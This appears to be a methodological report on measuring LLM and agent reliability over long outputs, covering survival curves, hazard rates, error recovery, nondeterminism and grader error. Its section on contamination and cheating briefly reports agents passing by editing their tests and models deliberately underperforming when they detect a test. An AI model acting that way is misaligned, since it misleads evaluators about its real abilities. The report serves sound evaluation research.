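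Very rare failures need a different method. To estimate a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error a tenth as large, evaluators would need about 10 million random samples. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that failures cluster on a few inputs. On one template for school mathematics problems, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7. They therefore sampled the risky inputs more often and gave each failure on them less weight. If a kind of input makes up 1% of normal use but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts one fiftieth as much. The method reduced the number of model calls by a factor of up to 156. It also showed that, of two models that both scored above 99.9%, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. The problems were short, and risky inputs may be harder to identify for long outputs.

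Extrapolation takes fewer samples than direct measurement but is less accurate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 samples. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

### Survival curves and cut-off runs

Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 different tasks, each requiring 100 steps of about 100 tokens, and a program finds the first wrong step in every run. Some runs reach a token limit before the end because the model used too many reasoning tokens. In this example, all the cut-offs come at the end of a row's steps.

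| Steps | Faultless runs at the start | First errors | Cut off without an error | Share without an error | Faultless so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 26–50 | 900 | 135 | 65 | 85% | 76.5% |
| 51–75 | 700 | 140 | 60 | 80% | 61.2% |
| 76–100 | 500 | 125 | 0 | 75% | 45.9% |

The last column multiplies the shares together, which gives a Kaplan–Meier survival curve. A run that was cut off counts up to the point where it stopped and is then left out, rather than treated as a success or a failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such curves for agents whose episodes end at step 20, and *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adds error bars using Greenwood's formula. Here the formula gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 49% for the final figure.

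Counting the cut-off runs as failures instead gives 37.5%, leaving them out gives 43%, and counting them as successes gives 50%. The 46% on the curve is right only if the cut-off runs would have done as well as the runs that continued. That is doubtful if the model writes more when it is stuck, so evaluators should also report the range from 37.5% to 50%. A generous limit reduces the problem. For example, Willette and colleagues allowed outputs up to one and a half times the target length of the input.

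The 46% success rate at step 100 does not show how the risk of failure changes along the output. The hazard rate rises from about 0.4% per step in the first quarter to 1.1% in the last. Evaluators who stopped at step 25 and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted 66% success at step 100. Serval recommends plotting the hazard as well, because a survival curve falls even when the hazard is constant. The full survival curve also lets readers choose their own threshold, as Nguyen and Fithian point out about METR's data. For this model, the 50% horizon is about 93 steps, the 80% horizon is 43, and the 99% horizon is fewer than three.

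If retries are allowed, a run can still succeed after an error, so the time of first success matters more than the time of first error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain of states to records of agents' runs and derives several common scores from the distribution of the time of first success. It also tests whether the chain fits the records, though mainly on simulated systems.

### What tasks of different lengths can show

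Ord and Hamilton inferred their hazard rates from tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like theirs, however precise, can't rule out a hazard that rises within every task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can hide the rise.

Repeated runs can reveal it. Compare doing a one-hour task twice with doing a two-hour task once. If the hazard is constant and a long task is like a short one continued, both have the same chance of complete success. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task is harder, because its second hour is riskier than a fresh start. In Zhao's model,

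P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds)

where k is above 1 if the hazard rises within a task. For example, if pairs of runs on one-hour tasks both succeed as often as single runs do on tasks of 1.4 hours, k is 2.

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the earlier of two data releases, pairs of runs from different batches gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the later release, the same was true of three of the five models with enough data. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, there was no such evidence for any of the ten strongest models in that release.

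Even the results that point to a rising hazard depend on Zhao's assumption that a long task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one. The difficulty of tasks for agents might instead grow faster than the time people need to complete them. To test this, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and planting errors in some runs.

### Separating the causes of late errors

In the imaginary data set, the hazard could have risen because later steps are harder, because the context is longer, or because the model's own mistakes made its later steps worse. To separate these causes, evaluators can take step 90 from every task and test it in three versions. In the first, the model gets the step alone, with all the information it needs. In the second, the step follows the model's own earlier output, with every error and its consequences corrected. In the third, evaluators leave the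 errors in place and score only whether the model does the new step correctly from the state it was given.

| Version of step 90 | Errors in 10,000 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 0.4% |
| After a corrected history | 110 | 1.1% |
| After the model's own history | 300 | 3.0% |

With only 1,000 trials of each, the first two results would be about 4 and 11 errors, too close to separate with confidence. If the evaluators had selected faultless runs instead of correcting the histories, the sample would probably have favored easier tasks.

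The step is the same in all three versions, so its difficulty can't explain the differences in error rate. The long context adds 0.7 percentage points, and the model's earlier mistakes add another 1.9 through self-conditioning. Only the long context reduces the chance of a faultless run, since self-conditioning can't cause a first error. If the hazard had stayed at 0.4%, 67% of the runs would have been faultless instead of 46%.

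Evaluators of an agent also have to decide whether to correct the files it changed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* varies the record of an error separately from the error's lasting consequence.

### Measuring recovery

Evaluators can measure the recovery rate by planting an error in a correct history and letting the model continue. Suppose they do this at step 50 in 1,000 runs, and 300 runs recover within five steps, 40 recover over the next 20 steps, 10 recover later, and 650 never recover.

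The recovery rate falls from about 7% per step at first to 0.3% over the next 20 steps. In Miranda's two-state chain, a constant 7% would mean that 97% of the runs recovered by step 100, but only 35% did. Because the rate changes, evaluators should plot recovery against the time since the error. If natural errors were as easy to repair as the planted ones, up to about 65% of the outputs would end correct, which is the 46% that had no errors plus about a third of the rest.

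Real agents show a similar pattern. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. Without outside help, the agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop repairs came within two steps. At that pace, nearly every desktop error would be repaired after 20 steps, yet 45% remained when the runs ended. Some of those errors may have come too late to repair, but a single recovery rate would probably describe these agents badly.

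Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Part of the difference may be due to task difficulty, since errors in easy tasks are probably easier to repair.

Planted errors avoid that problem, but they must resemble errors that agents make. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) plants only errors that occur naturally, at no more than twice their natural rate. It also controls the number of operations between an error and the first operation that uses the wrong information. An error that causes trouble at once is easier to notice than one that stays hidden until the final check.

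### Refusals and runs that differ

Evaluators should count refusals, early stops and wrong steps separately. They should report success both as a share of all requests and as a share of the runs in which the model attempted the whole task.

A refusal may come from the model provider's content filter rather than the agent. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that the filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of them. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Refusals can also vary by chance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B to a harmful request matched the model's usual behaviour 92.5% of the time, and taking three answers raised this to 95.1%.

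Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, because rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change which token is most probable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that when they ran one agent at temperature zero, two runs first differed at a median of token 56. In one example, a run in which the model wrote "Let me search" failed, while a run in which it wrote "Let me check" fixed the bug. Across all settings, an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten runs. It would typically take about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a two-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

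*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures the effect of grouping by processing the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts. It compares token probabilities only up to the first difference in the text, because the contexts differ after that. Serval, who ran a model locally and reloaded it before each run, found that the number of errors didn't vary. Graders should compare results rather than wording, because different text can lead to the same result. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), some clinical agents took different routes to the same medical orders.

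### Contamination, graders and cheating

A model may have seen a public test's answers in training, so evaluators can generate new tasks instead. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) invents a company, Baldrix Holdings, and a figure for it, so the model can't know the answer in advance and the evaluators can trace any false figure to its source. The model may still have practiced on the same kind of problem, however. METR points out that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade, so tasks graded by a program tend to overestimate performance on real work.

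Many long outputs have no program to grade them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that some criteria depend on the user, such as what tone is acceptable in an email. Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct outputs, a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. Missed errors make a model look more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues' judge found 55% of planted errors. If a grader catches only that share of bad outputs, 299 passes in a row rule out true failure rates above about 1.8%, rather than above 1%.

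Duan and colleagues had two models label errors independently, then had three researchers check every label against the record of the run. When the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run together. For larger tests, evaluators could check every reported failure and a random sample of the passes.

An agent can also pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests its program must pass. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it using only authorised actions, and evaluators of long tasks should report both rates. If 5% of an agent's passes came from cheating, a measured success rate of 99% would fall to about 94% once those passes were excluded. Kaur warns that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. More runs won't correct for this if the model behaves the same way in all of them.

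### Existing designs compared

| Design | Unit of length | Threshold or score | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | 50% and 80% success on whole tasks | Where runs fail, and 99% horizons |
| Sinha and colleagues' running totals | Step | 50% or 80% success | Planning and repair |
| Willette and colleagues' long lists | Record, at set token lengths | Share of correct records and of perfect documents | Repair, and models using reasoning |
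| Serval's ledger | Step, scored by ability | Hazard rate, no threshold | Models using reasoning, and realistic work |
| Khanal and colleagues' agent tasks | Human working time, in four groups | Success in all of three runs, and partial credit | High reliability |
| Duan and colleagues' error records | Agent step | Share of errors repaired | Success at a fixed length |
| Kim and colleagues' mathematics templates | One short problem | Failure rates well below 0.1% | Long outputs |

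None of these designs both tests for 99% success at 10,000 tokens and separates the causes of failure. Separating the causes would take many more tokens than testing for 99% success. The test for 99% success would take 3 million output tokens for 299 full-length runs. Separating the causes with 10,000 trials would take roughly 90 million input tokens for each of the two versions with a history, because about 9,000 tokens come before step 90.
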